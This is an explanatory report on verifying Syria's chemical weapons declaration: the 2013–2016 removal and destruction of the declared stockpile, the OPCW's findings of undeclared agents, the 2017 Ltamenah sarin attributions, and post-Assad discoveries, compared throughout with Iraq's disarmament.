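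Syria wrecked its declared production and filling equipment by the end of October, a day ahead of the deadline. The Peninsula's *Syria chemical arms facilities destroyed* (2013) correctly described this equipment as "declared", but its claim that Syria could "no longer produce any new chemical weapons" did not follow, because Syria could have kept equipment it had not declared.

### Removal by sea

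The Convention normally forbids a state to hand its chemical weapons to anyone else. But Syria said that it could not pay to destroy its chemicals and could not easily do so in the middle of a war, and the Security Council had authorised other countries to take them. The OPCW's *Detailed Requirements for the Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) set a date for each stage. The OPCW's *Overall Report on the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2014) gives most of the results:

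| Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disable production and filling equipment | 1 November 2013 | On time |
| Ship out mustard and the main binary ingredients | 31 December 2013 | Finished 23 June 2014 |
| Destroy unfilled munitions | 31 January 2014 | Finished by 23 December 2013 |
| Ship out most other chemicals | 5 February 2014 | Finished 23 June 2014 |
| Destroy isopropanol, an ordinary alcohol used in making sarin, inside Syria | 1 March 2014 | Finished by 23 May 2014 |
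| Demolish production facilities | 15 March 2014 | 13 of 26 by July 2014 |
| Destroy the chemicals shipped abroad | 30 June 2014 | Finished January 2016 |

Syria had to bring the chemicals by road to the port of Latakia, where Danish and Norwegian cargo ships collected them under naval escort. The first load reached the port on 7 January 2014 and the twentieth and last on 23 June. The final 18 containers, about 8 per cent of the total, came from a store that Syria said it had been unable to reach for several months. Inspectors checked their contents near Damascus and again at the port.

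In early July, at the Italian port of Gioia Tauro, crews moved the mustard and DF, the main ingredient of sarin, onto the American ship Cape Ray. The ship's two hydrolysis units, which break chemicals down by reacting them with water, neutralised both in the Mediterranean. Plants in Germany and Finland treated the liquid waste, and companies in Britain, Finland and the United States destroyed the other chemicals. Later in 2014 the OPCW reported that all the category one chemicals and 65 per cent of category two had been destroyed, or 93 per cent of the total.

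The last of the chemicals to be destroyed was hydrogen fluoride, held in 75 cylinders in Texas. Some of the cylinders were so decayed that the contractor had to develop a special way to treat them. In early January 2016, eighteen months after the deadline, the OPCW announced that all the chemicals Syria had declared had been destroyed.

Inspectors checked the chemicals before they left Syria and verified their destruction abroad, so there is little reason to doubt that the declared 1,300 tonnes are gone. UNSCOM never had evidence this good for the weapons that Iraq destroyed on its own.

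### The missing word

Two days after the last shipment, the OPCW confirmed that "100% of the declared Priority 1 and 2 chemicals" had left Syria. Priority 1 covered mustard and the main binary ingredients, and Priority 2 covered most of the rest. The percentage was calculated from Syria's own list, so it did not show whether that list was complete.

The same report showed that the OPCW was still trying to complete the list. Its experts had gone to Damascus in May to ask about gaps, and Syria had agreed to write a history of its programme. The report also summarised early findings that someone was using a toxic chemical, most likely chlorine, "in a systematic manner" in attacks in Syria. The attacks suggested that chemical warfare there was not over, but they did not in themselves show that Syria had kept part of its old stockpile. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical that a state has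 to declare only if it holds it as a weapon.

The OPCW never certified Syria free of chemical weapons, though people often say it did. According to al-bab's *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader for chemical weapons talks*, the OPCW's findings covered only what Syria had declared, but claims that Syria had no chemical weapons left spread on social media. The OPCW's decision of November 2013 did call for a certificate, but Syria was to issue it, once all its weapons had been destroyed or removed from the country. The inspectors were to confirm each stage of the plan. In May 2026 the OPCW was still reporting that the declaration "cannot be considered as accurate and complete".

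On 23 June 2014, in *Removal of Declared Chemical Materials from Syria*, Kerry (2014) correctly said that "100 percent of the declared chemicals" were out of Syria. He also complained that Syria had been slow to destroy its production facilities and said he was deeply concerned by reports of chlorine attacks. In an NBC television interview that July, however, he left out "declared" and said that the deal had got 100 per cent of the chemical weapons out. In January 2017 Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, told NPR that Syria had voluntarily and verifiably given up its chemical weapons stockpile, although she also referred in the interview to "known" weapons.

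Omitting the word "declared" turned a claim about the chemical weapons on Syria's list into a claim about all the chemical weapons in Syria. Kerry had used the word a month earlier, so he evidently knew it mattered, but he may have been speaking loosely on television. Rice's claim is harder to defend. Inspectors had verified that Syria gave up what it declared, but by 2017 they had been publicly questioning the declaration for more than two years.

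Like American officials, the OPCW sometimes left out the word "declared". When the last ship was loaded, its Director-General, Üzümcü (2014), said in *OPCW announces final CW shipment out of Syria* that "an entire arsenal" of chemical weapons had never before been removed from a country in civil war. Near the end he added that parts of the declaration still needed clarifying, but CBS News' *All of Syria's declared chemical weapons removed, official says* and others quoted the line about the entire arsenal. In its July report the OPCW wrote that it had verified the destruction of "the entire stockpile" of Syria's unfilled munitions, again without "declared". When the last cylinders were destroyed, an OPCW spokesman said "One hundred percent has been destroyed". The New Arab's *Syria's chemical weapon stash '100 percent destroyed'* (2016) put the figure in its headline, though the article said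 that it applied to the declared arsenal.

### Was the deal still worth making?

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Removal of all declared chemicals from Syria a major achievement* (2014) called the removal "remarkable and unprecedented". The removal mattered even if the declaration was incomplete, because Assad's forces could no longer use the declared chemicals and no rebel or jihadist group could capture them. Capture was a real danger, since one declared site was already outside the government's control in 2013 and the government could not reach one of its stores for months.

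Air strikes would probably have achieved less against the stockpile. The chemicals were spread over a dozen stores, and bombing those might have released some of the chemicals or left the rest unguarded during a civil war. Strikes could, however, have punished Assad for Ghouta and perhaps deterred him from another attack.

Even so, a government can hand over nearly all its chemical weapons and keep enough to go on killing people. If Syria had held back 1 per cent as much as it declared, it would have had about 13 tonnes, enough to fill more than 80 bombs with the amount Iraq used in each. The deal greatly reduced the scale of chemical warfare Syria could wage, but it could not rule out further sarin attacks.

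The short deadlines also caused problems. Trapp (2015) judged the mission a success in *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria*, a review based on staff interviews and questionnaires. But he found that much of the information needed to plan the mission was missing, incomplete or uncertain when it began, and that staff had to improvise. The experts who examined the declaration for gaps first visited in April 2014, six months after Syria submitted it.

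Moving the chemicals first made sense because they were in a war zone and the paperwork could wait. But by the time inspectors pressed their questions, the threat of air strikes had receded and governments had announced success.

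## How did inspectors learn that Syria's declaration was incomplete?

The OPCW's Declaration Assessment Team first went to Damascus in April 2014, before the last of the declared chemicals had left Syria. Over the next three years the team found gaps and contradictions in the declaration, but most of them might have had innocent explanations, as many of Iraq's did. Then, in March and April 2017, someone used sarin against two rebel-held towns. The attacks made Syria's case different from Iraq's, where inspectors had argued for years about weapons that nobody could find.

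### How the assessment team worked

The team compared Syria's declaration with documents, interviews and chemical samples. It did much of this in rounds of consultations with the Syrian National Authority, the government office that dealt with the OPCW. *Letter dated 26 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (Guterres, 2024) forwarded the OPCW's summary of the twenty-seventh round to the Security Council. In May 2024 the team held technical meetings in Damascus, visited three declared sites, took eight samples and interviewed three people who had worked, or might have worked, in the weapons programme.

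When a laboratory result did not match the declaration, the team asked Syria for a scientifically plausible explanation that inspectors could check. If the explanation was inadequate, the team could record the discrepancy as an outstanding issue.

In 2016 Ahmet Üzümcü, then the OPCW's Director-General, complained that many of Syria's answers were "not scientifically or technically plausible", according to al-bab. He also said that new information from Syria sometimes contradicted its earlier statements. The changes alone did not prove deceit, but a true correction should fit the physical evidence better than the version it replaces, and inspectors found that many of Syria's corrections did not.

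### A plant that Syria said it had never used

Syria declared that one of its production plants had never made chemical agents or filled weapons with them. The OPCW reviewed all the evidence, including samples, and concluded that the plant had made nerve agents, filled weapons with them, or both. Syria denied it, according to al-bab's *Outstanding issues fuel suspicion Syria hiding chemical weapons* (2020). The OPCW did not name the plant. The journalist Colum Lynch had earlier seen a confidential report by the assessment team that described similar disputes about two sites. One was Hafir, an underground facility on the outskirts of Damascus.

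In October 2020 the OPCW asked Syria to declare the types and quantities of nerve agent involved. Twenty months later, the OPCW said it was still waiting for a reply, according to *Letter dated 30 June 2022 from the Secretary-General* (Guterres, 2022).

Inspectors had already verified the destruction of every production facility Syria had declared, so the plant itself was no longer a danger. But if Syria had omitted the plant's output from its production figures, its accounts could have balanced while the nerve agent remained in storage. Inspectors could tell from the samples that nerve agent had been present, but not how many tonnes the plant had made.

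### Traces in containers and a laboratory

In late 2020 inspectors took samples from several large containers and found a chemical warfare agent that Syria had never declared producing. Global Issues' *Nearly 8 years on, ‘gaps, inconsistencies, discrepancies’ remain over Syria chemical weapons* (2021) reports that the OPCW found Syria's explanation insufficient and thought the agent might indicate undeclared production. The OPCW opened a new outstanding issue about the agent. By October 2023 inspectors had also told Syria about unexpected chemicals in samples from a second site. Inspectors found these undeclared chemicals at sites that Syria itself had declared.

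The OPCW also regularly inspected two branches of the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, the state body behind the weapons programme, at Barzah and Jamrayah. In November 2018 its inspectors detected a chemical at Barzah that the Convention restricts. A year later, according to the OPCW, they inspected both branches and found nothing that broke the rules. The OPCW and Syria exchanged letters about the 2018 finding, but it was still unexplained in 2024. By then inspectors had also noticed another chemical at Barzah, which has both civilian and military uses, and could not establish where it came from.

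Some evidence disappeared in Syria's custody. In November 2020 inspectors examined two chlorine cylinders from a 2018 attack on the town of Douma. In July 2021 Syria reported that an attack on a former production facility had destroyed them. The facility was 60 kilometres from where inspectors had seen the cylinders, and Syria had moved them without the OPCW's permission. The OPCW asked why, and three years later Syria had not answered.

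### Two thousand converted bombs

Syria said it had converted 2,000 chemical bombs into conventional ones and used them before it joined the Convention. According to the OPCW (2020), inspectors had no documents or physical evidence to confirm this.

The claim could have been true, since Syria's air force was fighting a civil war and had good reason to fill spare bomb casings with explosives. It would also help explain why Syria declared far more chemicals than its remaining munitions seemed able to hold. But 2,000 bombs were more than all the unfilled munitions in the original declaration, and if the air force had dropped them, inspectors would have nothing left to count. Inspectors had faced the same problem after Iraq blew up its weapons in the desert, although there they could at least dig at the sites.

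### Twenty-six outstanding issues

The team had opened 26 outstanding issues by May 2026 and resolved seven. The OPCW said the other 19 involved "large quantities of potentially undeclared and/or unverified" agents and munitions. The number of issues is a poor measure of how much Syria was hiding, since one issue might concern a few missing papers and another a whole plant's output. Further sampling could also add issues, as it did in 2021, even if Syria's holdings had not changed.

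Syria amended its declaration 20 times, admitting to more than it had first declared, and al-bab notes that the government itself eventually acknowledged that the first version was incomplete. Some of the omissions may have been accidental, because officials compiled the list in a few weeks during a war. After Assad fell, former Syrian weapons experts gave the OPCW further information indicating that the old government had not declared its whole programme, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026).

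Until 2017, governments could still give Syria the benefit of the doubt if they wanted to, because the OPCW had qualified its summary with the word "potentially". Inspectors had strong evidence that the declaration contained errors, but Syria might no longer have had the agents it had made and failed to declare. Iraq had been in a similar position in 2002, and its missing stockpiles turned out not to exist.

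### Four attacks in twelve days

In March 2017 armed groups advanced to within five kilometres of Hama and could fire rockets at its airbase. Syrian forces counter-attacked. Ltamenah, a small town north-west of Hama, was a supply centre for the armed groups. The nearby town of Khan Shaykhun was one of the bases for their offensive.

| Date | Place | Chemical | Who identified the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
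| 24 March 2017 | Farmland south of Ltamenah | Sarin | Investigation and Identification Team, April 2020 |
| 25 March 2017 | Ltamenah hospital | Chlorine | Investigation and Identification Team, April 2020 |
| 30 March 2017 | South of Ltamenah | Sarin | Investigation and Identification Team, April 2020 |
| 4 April 2017 | Khan Shaykhun | Sarin | Joint Investigative Mechanism, October 2017 |

The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission started investigating the Khan Shaykhun attack the day after it happened. While doing so, it also received information about Ltamenah (OPCW, 2017). It first heard about the sarin attack of 24 March during this work. That attack was the earliest use of sarin that the mission had established since Syria gave up its declared stock.

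The Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the OPCW and the United Nations, had the task of identifying the attacker at Khan Shaykhun. In October 2017 it concluded that the Syrian government was responsible. Russia then vetoed an extension of the mechanism's mandate in the Security Council. The OPCW's own Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) started work in June 2019. It had 33 incidents to choose from and began with the three at Ltamenah.

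In April 2020 the IIT reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian Su-22 warplanes from Shayrat airbase had dropped the two sarin bombs and that a Syrian helicopter had dropped the chlorine. The sarin affected at least 16 people in the first attack and at least 60 in the second. "Reasonable grounds" is the standard the International Criminal Court uses for an arrest warrant, which is lower than its standard for a conviction. It is also well short of the "100 per cent proven" that Russia's foreign minister had demanded in 2013 before the Security Council could punish Syria.

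### How the samples reached the laboratory

Syria refused to recognise the IIT and did not let it visit Ltamenah. The investigators interviewed 20 people and relied on videos, satellite images, flight data, and samples and bomb fragments that others had collected. This was a weakness, because someone could have tampered with an object before the OPCW received it. To address this, investigators had to establish the chain of custody, a record of who held each item between the scene of the attack and the laboratory.

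Almost eleven months after the 24 March attack, the Fact-Finding Mission received an important piece of metal from the crater. The IIT reconstructed the metal's history from OPCW records, witness interviews and videos shot at the time. A specialist institute confirmed where the videos were filmed. The IIT did the same for a soil sample taken from the crater two days after the attack. Two laboratories found sarin on the metal and in the soil. The IIT could not fully trace a second large piece of metal or establish where it came from, so it left that piece out of this part of the investigation.

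The fragments from both sarin attacks matched a type of chemical bomb that only Syria had built. Syria said that by November 2013 it had destroyed all such bombs or used them as conventional weapons. Munitions experts told the IIT that a converted bomb would have broken into smaller, sharper fragments and scattered them farther. So at least some of these bombs had apparently been neither destroyed nor converted.

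Two sealed parts from the bomb of 30 March gave even better evidence. They were still intact, and experts had great difficulty opening them. They contained chemicals typical of Syrian sarin. Someone trying to frame the government could have splashed sarin on the outside of a fragment, but could hardly have put it inside these parts without leaving signs of tampering.

### Matching the sarin to Syria's stock

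Sarin contains impurities that depend on the raw materials and the method used to make it. Chemists can compare these impurities to judge whether two samples came from the same process. The Syrian programme also used an additive, hexamine. Because hexamine has ordinary industrial uses, finding it alone in a bomb crater would prove little, but finding it with sarin and the impurities characteristic of the Syrian process is much harder to explain by chance.

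Investigators could compare the samples from Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun with Syria's own DF, a sarin ingredient, because Syria had surrendered its declared stock. Three laboratories analysed five samples of this DF. One also made test batches of sarin from two of the five samples and, for comparison, from its own DF. The chemicals found in these experiments strongly correlated with those in the samples from the two sites. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks* reports that the IIT had identified a key chemical component linking the Ltamenah sarin to the government's.

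The IIT knew of no other state or group that had made sarin of this type. The public can't check the chemistry, since the OPCW classified the detailed analysis, but every member of the Convention can read it, including Syria and Russia.

When Syria gave up its declared chemicals, it supplied the evidence that later tied it to the attacks. If it had destroyed its DF without inspectors in 2013, as Iraq did with its weapons in 1991, chemists would have found it much harder to identify whose sarin was used in Ltamenah.

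### Were the attacks staged?

Syria and Russia denied that the government was responsible, according to i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. Syria argued that armed groups had an interest in faking chemical attacks to turn world opinion against it. The IIT considered claims that these groups had filmed staged scenes, trained civilians to fake symptoms and contaminated sites with chemicals, perhaps including sarin brought from Libya. It asked Syria for evidence of these claims but received none and found none elsewhere.

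The armed groups had a motive, and the IIT acknowledged that someone who knew the soil and used the right amount of explosive could have produced similar craters. But they would have needed sarin with the right impurities and the right kind of Syrian bomb. They might have captured both from the government, but Syria itself ruled this out by insisting that its chemical stockpile had always been under its full control.

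Another possibility was that armed groups had collected old, contaminated fragments from a testing range. The IIT identified one range where Syria had tested chemical bombs and learned that fighters close to Islamic State had come near it, but could not confirm that they had captured the range. It also had information that Syria had tested this type of bomb there with mustard agent, not sarin.

The attack of 24 March is especially hard to explain as propaganda, because hardly anyone publicised it. People who had obtained sarin and staged an air strike while a Syrian plane was overhead would presumably have told the world about it. Instead, the OPCW learned of the incident by chance while investigating another one.

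The Fact-Finding Mission did not confirm every allegation. In June 2024 it reported that it had too little information to say whether anyone had used toxic chemicals in two other incidents in 2017, as Guterres told the Security Council. The IIT decided not to count Syria's refusal to cooperate as evidence of guilt. The Security Council had been stricter with Iraq in 2002, when it treated any failure to cooperate fully as a breach.

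### Why chlorine proved less than sarin

The chlorine cylinder dropped on 25 March broke through the roof of Ltamenah's hospital while a surgeon was operating. He died a few hours later, and the gas affected at least 30 people.

A state can legally own tonnes of chlorine because it has many industrial uses. Chlorine is also much harder to trace than sarin. Soil near the cylinders contained more chloride than soil farther away, which supported the witnesses' accounts. But no single chemical can prove that chlorine gas was present or show where it came from. A medical expert also could not attribute the victims' symptoms to chlorine with high confidence. The IIT based its finding against the Syrian air force mainly on witnesses, flight data, a video of the helicopter and the shape of the cylinder.

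Even if investigators had been certain that Syria dropped chlorine, they would have learned little about its old stockpile, because an air force could buy chlorine cylinders the week before an attack.

Sarin has practically no civilian use, and making it takes specialised chemicals and skills. If Syrian planes dropped it in 2017, Syria had either kept some of its old weapons or started making them again, and its assurances were false either way. Even if a disobedient unit had hidden the sarin from the government, the declaration would still have been incomplete. The IIT thought a disobedient unit unlikely and said that only the highest levels of the armed forces could have ordered such attacks, although it could not trace the specific orders.

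Suppose instead that rebels had stolen Syrian sarin and released it. Syria would be innocent of the attacks, but its claim that it had never lost control of its stockpile would be false.

The attacks showed much less about how much sarin Syria still had. Investigators had evidence of a few bombs, which could have been the last of a small reserve or a sample from a large one. They could not tell from the impurities whether Syria had kept old ingredients or made new ones by the same process. The IIT received information that in March 2017 Syria was keeping ingredients for sarin at a site in Homs province and chemical weapons at Shayrat airbase. It also heard that senior officers had told former members of Branch 450, a unit that once stored and filled chemical weapons, to prepare items for the defence of Hama. Syria had officially dissolved that unit in 2013. But inspectors had not checked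 these places at the time, and nobody could have worked out the size of a stockpile from such reports.

### Why nobody asked for a challenge inspection

If a member of the Convention suspects another of hiding a site, Article IX lets it request a challenge inspection of any place in that state's territory, declared or not. The inspected state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The Director-General can't start a challenge inspection without a member's request.

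No member asked for one in Syria before the suspension of 2021, and none had done so anywhere else since the Convention took effect in 1997. There are several likely reasons:

- Resolution 2118 already entitled inspectors to "immediate and unfettered access" to any site in Syria. A challenge inspection would have given them little extra authority, and Syria was ignoring the authority they had.
- The requesting state would have had to name a place. A government with a good tip might have had to expose its source, while one without a tip would have been guessing.
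- Syria could have moved bombs before anyone arrived. The rules allow the inspected state to keep a team out of the site itself for up to 108 hours after it reaches the country, and to cover up sensitive equipment.
- Inspectors would have needed protection in a war zone, mostly from the government they were investigating.
- If they had found nothing, Syria could have presented the result as proof of its innocence.

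The last risk probably mattered a good deal, although governments seldom discuss such calculations in public. They may also have worried that a procedure they used against Syria could one day be used against them.

A request for access could have been useful even if Syria had turned inspectors away. Refusing would have openly broken the treaty's clearest rule on access, so governments could have shown that Syria was in breach without arguing about impurities and chains of custody.

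### The suspension of 2021

OPCW members acted after the IIT named the Syrian air force as responsible for chemical attacks. Russia could block action in the Security Council, but no country has a veto in the OPCW. On 9 July 2020, the Executive Council adopted a decision stating that Syria's use of chemical weapons showed "by direct implication" that it had not declared and destroyed them all, according to HSToday. Six years of questions about the declaration had not formally settled this.

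The Council gave Syria 90 days to do three things:

- declare where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah;
- declare all the chemical weapons it still had, including any chlorine held for use as a weapon;
- resolve every outstanding issue in its original declaration.

It also ordered inspections twice a year at the Shayrat and Hama airbases. In May 2026, the OPCW was still waiting for security conditions that would allow the inspections.

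Syria now faced the cheater's dilemma, as Iraq had in the 1990s. To meet the first demand, it would have had to admit that it had gassed people with weapons it claimed not to own. The decision offered little in return for confessing, and the Council had separately called for those responsible to face justice. When the 90 days ran out in October, Syria had met none of the three demands.

On 21 April 2021, the Conference of the States Parties suspended Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the OPCW. Syria would regain them once the Director-General reported that it had met all three demands. It remained a member, still bound by all its obligations. The suspension came more than four years after the first attack on Ltamenah, and i24NEWS calls it largely symbolic.

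The suspension did not make Syria more cooperative. At the end of April the OPCW tried to arrange more consultations in Damascus for May. According to al-bab's *Syria escalates non cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021), Syria did not reply until August, when it suggested October. It then refused a visa to a team member who had visited Syria repeatedly over the previous seven years. Guterres later reported that this was the team's lead technical expert. Syria also demanded that the expert be excluded from a smaller meeting proposed for Beirut. Syrian officials may have wanted to avoid someone who remembered their earlier answers. In May 2022 the OPCW offered to continue by letter, which had already produced less than visits between 2016 and 2019, and Syria accepted.

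## What was found after both governments had fallen?

Saddam Hussein's government fell in April 2003 and Bashar al-Assad's in December 2024, and neither had ever satisfied its inspectors. Searchers could then enter military bases, question former weapons officials and read captured files, which let them check what inspectors and intelligence agencies had believed.

### The search in Iraq

The United States, not the UN, ran the search in Iraq. An army task force first searched the sites on intelligence lists, mostly without success. The Iraq Survey Group took over in mid-2003 with more than a thousand people, including weapons experts, interrogators and translators. David Kay, a former nuclear inspector, led it until January 2004, when he resigned and told a Senate committee that "we were almost all wrong" about Iraq's weapons. Charles Duelfer succeeded him and issued the group's main report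 in autumn 2004, followed by several short papers in 2005.

The Group relied more on questioning the people who had run the programmes and comparing their answers with captured documents than on searching buildings. It could not have searched everywhere. In October 2003 Kay told Congress that Iraq had about 130 large ammunition depots, some covering more than 50 square miles, and that his teams had examined only about ten. According to the final report, there were too many conventional munitions to check them all, so the Group inspected the places most likely to hold chemical weapons.

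| Programme | The Group's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq ended it in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it |
| Chemical | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991, and there was no credible sign that it made more |
| Biological | Iraq appears to have destroyed its undeclared weapons in 1991 and 1992, and probably the remaining bulk agent |
| Missiles | No evidence that Iraq kept any imported long-range missiles, though it was designing new ones that would have broken the 150-kilometre limit |

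The Group also settled two arguments from before the war. It judged that two trailers captured in 2003, which the CIA had first taken for mobile germ factories, almost certainly made hydrogen. It found that the aluminium tubes were best explained as rocket parts.

So the main American and British claim was false. But Iraq's declaration of December 2002 was incomplete. The Group found that the intelligence service had run undeclared laboratories that tested poisons, mainly for its own operations. A scientist had kept a vial of live botulinum bacteria in his home refrigerator since 1993. Mahdi Obeidi dug up centrifuge drawings and parts he had buried in his garden in the early 1990s. None of this amounted to a weapon, but any one of these omissions could have counted as a breach under Resolution 1441.

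### The anthrax near the palace

The Group's most useful explanation concerned the anthrax. UNMOVIC had doubted Iraq's claim that it had poured all of it away at Al Hakam, because some had been stored elsewhere during the Gulf War and there was little reason to bring it back. Iraqi scientists told the Group that they had inactivated anthrax and dumped it at Radwaniyah, west of Baghdad, within sight of one of Saddam's main palaces. They had been too frightened to tell their own government, so Iraq kept giving the UN a false account.

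If they were telling the truth, UNMOVIC was right that the story of the anthrax's return to Al Hakam was a lie, but wrong to conclude that the anthrax had survived. Saddam and his ministers could not have corrected the declaration in 2003, because the people who knew what had happened were hiding it from them too.

This account rests largely on what captured scientists said. The Group said it lacked the evidence to document the complete destruction of the biological agents. No one found the 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent that the air force document had put in question. After eighteen months in an occupied country, the Group still left open the possibility that some weapons had existed in 2003, although not enough to matter militarily.

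Some people suspected that Iraq had moved its weapons to Syria before the war. In 2005 the Iraq Survey Group called an official transfer unlikely, because no senior Iraqi it questioned knew of one. But it had stopped investigating this when Iraq became too dangerous, and could not rule out a smaller, unofficial shipment.

### The old shells

By the time of its main report, the Iraq Survey Group had collected 53 chemical munitions, all apparently made before the 1991 war. In May 2004, a roadside bomb in Baghdad was found to contain a sarin shell. The people who planted it probably did not know it contained sarin.

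The total later grew much larger. C. J. Chivers of the New York Times reported in 2014 that American troops had found roughly 5,000 chemical warheads, shells and bombs between 2004 and 2011, and that the US government had kept most of the finds secret. The largest find was more than 2,400 rockets at Taji, north of Baghdad. Many of the munitions had corroded and their contents had decayed, but some could still injure people. Chivers counted 17 American service members and seven Iraqi police officers who had been exposed to the chemicals.

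These finds don't support the claim governments made in 2003 that Iraq had a usable stockpile and was adding to it. The 5,000 munitions were left over from a programme for which Iraq had declared more than 200,000, and there is no sign that Saddam's government was keeping them for use. Some people still took the finds as proof that the invasion had been justified.

The finds do confirm the inspectors' narrower suspicion that Iraq's figures for its old munitions were unreliable. Some of the recovered mustard shells may have been among the 550 that were missing, but nobody could tell without full records. The 550 were still unaccounted for when the Security Council closed UNMOVIC in June 2007.

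### What inspectors found in Syria

In Syria, by contrast, inspectors found more evidence to support their suspicion that the country's chemical declaration was incomplete. OPCW teams began visiting suspected sites in March 2025. By late May 2026, they had visited more than 20, taken 19 samples and interviewed former chemical weapons experts several times, according to the OPCW's monthly report.

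The early results were modest. In August 2025 the inspectors sampled decaying buried barrels, and laboratories detected a chemical warfare agent and a breakdown product of it. Samples taken in January 2026 contained a second agent. By May the OPCW thought at least four of the sites it had visited might have belonged in Syria's declaration.

That month a team went to several high-priority sites in the centre and north of the country, near the coast, and found the dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, as well as chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "momentous discovery". There were 19 outstanding issues before the discovery, and diplomats still counted 19 in September, so UN News' *Syria* went too far in writing that the find closed a long-standing gap in Syria's accounts. France's delegate was more accurate when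 he said that the find was only beginning to reveal what Syria had hidden.

In June the new government amended the declaration to include the production facility, the empty munitions and the chemical, which is used to make nerve agents. It also declared two stores for the newly found items, at Al-Qutayfa and Homs. In August inspectors checked one of the stores and found that the inventory matched the new declaration. They then verified the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs.

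The American delegate told the Security Council that the munitions due for destruction were M4000 bombs and Volcano rockets, according to a United Nations transcript. Attackers had used similar bombs at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and similar rockets at Ghouta in 2013. The OPCW's investigators had also identified the sarin bombs dropped on Ltamenah as M4000s. The M4000s found in 2026 are very hard to reconcile with the old government's claim that it had none left by November 2013.

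These finds reveal less about how much nerve agent Syria kept. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) refers to "large quantities of lethal" undeclared weapons, but the munitions Syria declared in June were empty. Nakamitsu gave no quantity for the nerve-agent ingredient. The 42 bombs are about 2 per cent of the 2,000 the old government said it had converted to conventional use, so most of that claim remains untested.

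### Two sets of figures

Syria's new government has been giving out its own figures, which are often higher or more definite than those of the OPCW and the UN:

| | OPCW and UN | Syrian officials |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions found by May 2026 | "Dozens" | More than 70 |
| Munitions destroyed by November 2026 | 42 aerial bombs | Also a first "chemical missile" |
| Inspections | More than 20 locations by May | 32 visits by June |
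| Documents | 37 boxes by March, and thousands more pages in May | More than 60,000 pages by June and 100,000 by November |

The two columns need not conflict, because "dozens" could mean 70 and inspectors may have visited some sites twice. Mohammad Katoub, Syria's envoy to the OPCW, gave the figure of more than 70. He also said that the finds included raw ingredients for sarin, according to Hit 96.7's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons programme recovered*. The OPCW was still analysing the chemicals at the time.

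The missile is harder to identify. Raed al-Saleh, Syria's emergency minister, announced its destruction at the OPCW's annual conference on 23 November and said the OPCW had verified it. Shatta (2026), in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, a report for the state news agency, quotes him calling it a historic turning point. The OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, spoke the next day, and the agency's account of her speech mentions the 42 bombs but no missile. Arabic uses the same word for a rocket and a missile, so al-Saleh may have meant one of the Volcano rockets.

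According to SANA, Dallafior reported that early in November a team had identified what was "probably" equipment for producing or using chemical weapons. The find is only a lead until inspectors have examined the equipment.

Syria's nuclear declarations were also false. After visits in August 2026, the IAEA concluded that Assad's government had failed to report nuclear material and facilities, including a reactor under construction in Deir el-Zour, according to the Associated Press' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026).

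### Why an honest government still can't finish the list

Syria's new leaders have little reason to hide Assad's weapons. The cheater's dilemma does not apply to them, because they can disclose everything they find and the blame falls on him. They have let inspectors in, handed over files and arranged interviews, but they still can't say that the declaration is complete.

One reason is that Syria's new government doesn't know what the old one had. Lennie Phillips, who led an OPCW fact-finding team in Syria from 2015 to 2017, told the Security Council in March 2026 that the new government had "no institutional knowledge" of the chemical weapons programme, according to the United Nations. He thought former officials were unlikely to give accurate information. Many of them would be describing crimes they could be tried for.

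In the 1990s, UNSCOM could say that Iraq must explain the gaps because Iraq had the information. This usual argument for putting the burden of proof on the state is weaker for Syria's new government, which has the same legal duty but has to work out the programme's history from boxes of paper, much as the inspectors do. The OPCW (2026) has in effect started again, with a full inventory of sites, equipment and munitions.

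Evidence has also gone missing under the new government. Syria told the OPCW that it had found 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo. When inspectors came to see them in late January 2026, the cylinders were gone. On the last day of their visit, the inspectors saw pieces at a scrapyard that might have come from the cylinders. The Syrian army opened an investigation, which had not finished by May.

Someone may have sold the cylinders for scrap, which would be unsurprising in a poor country full of wreckage. But inspectors could no longer count them or easily find out what they had held. If this had happened under Assad, many governments would have assumed he was hiding something. But this government had reported the cylinders itself, so the episode also shows how easily an honest state can lose the proof it needs.

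War had already damaged much of the rest. Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites after Assad fell, saying it wanted to keep the weapons away from extremists. Bombing a store can destroy the weapons inside, but like Iraq's secret destruction of weapons in 1991, it also makes it harder to prove what was there. At other sites, inspectors have to get past mines, booby traps and unexploded bombs. Andrew Moore of the HALO Trust, a mine-clearance charity, told the Council that teams could deal with these given enough money and training, and suggested a two-year project to build Syria's own capacity.

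Fighting in the region has repeatedly delayed the work. OPCW staff left Syria on 17 March 2026 and resumed their visits only after security improved. In September, Syria's ambassador told the Council that Israeli attacks had at times completely halted inspections and destruction.

Inspections would be slow even without such interruptions. In its first fourteen months, the OPCW visited a little over 20 of the more than 100 suspected sites it had information about. At that pace, visiting the rest once would take at least another four years. The OPCW started with the most promising sites, so extrapolating from the May finds to the unvisited sites would not give a reliable estimate of what is left.

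In October 2025 the OPCW's Executive Council agreed that Syria could, in exceptional cases, quickly destroy chemical remnants where they were found, under verification. This avoids the danger of, for example, moving a leaking barrel through a minefield, but it may also destroy evidence of who filled the barrel and when, which prosecutors will want. The OPCW and Syria have therefore been working on procedures to preserve that evidence before destruction.

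### Getting its vote back

Under the 2021 decision, Syria could recover its rights in the OPCW only by meeting all three demands that followed the Ltamenah findings. In May 2026 the OPCW reported that Syria had still completed none of them.

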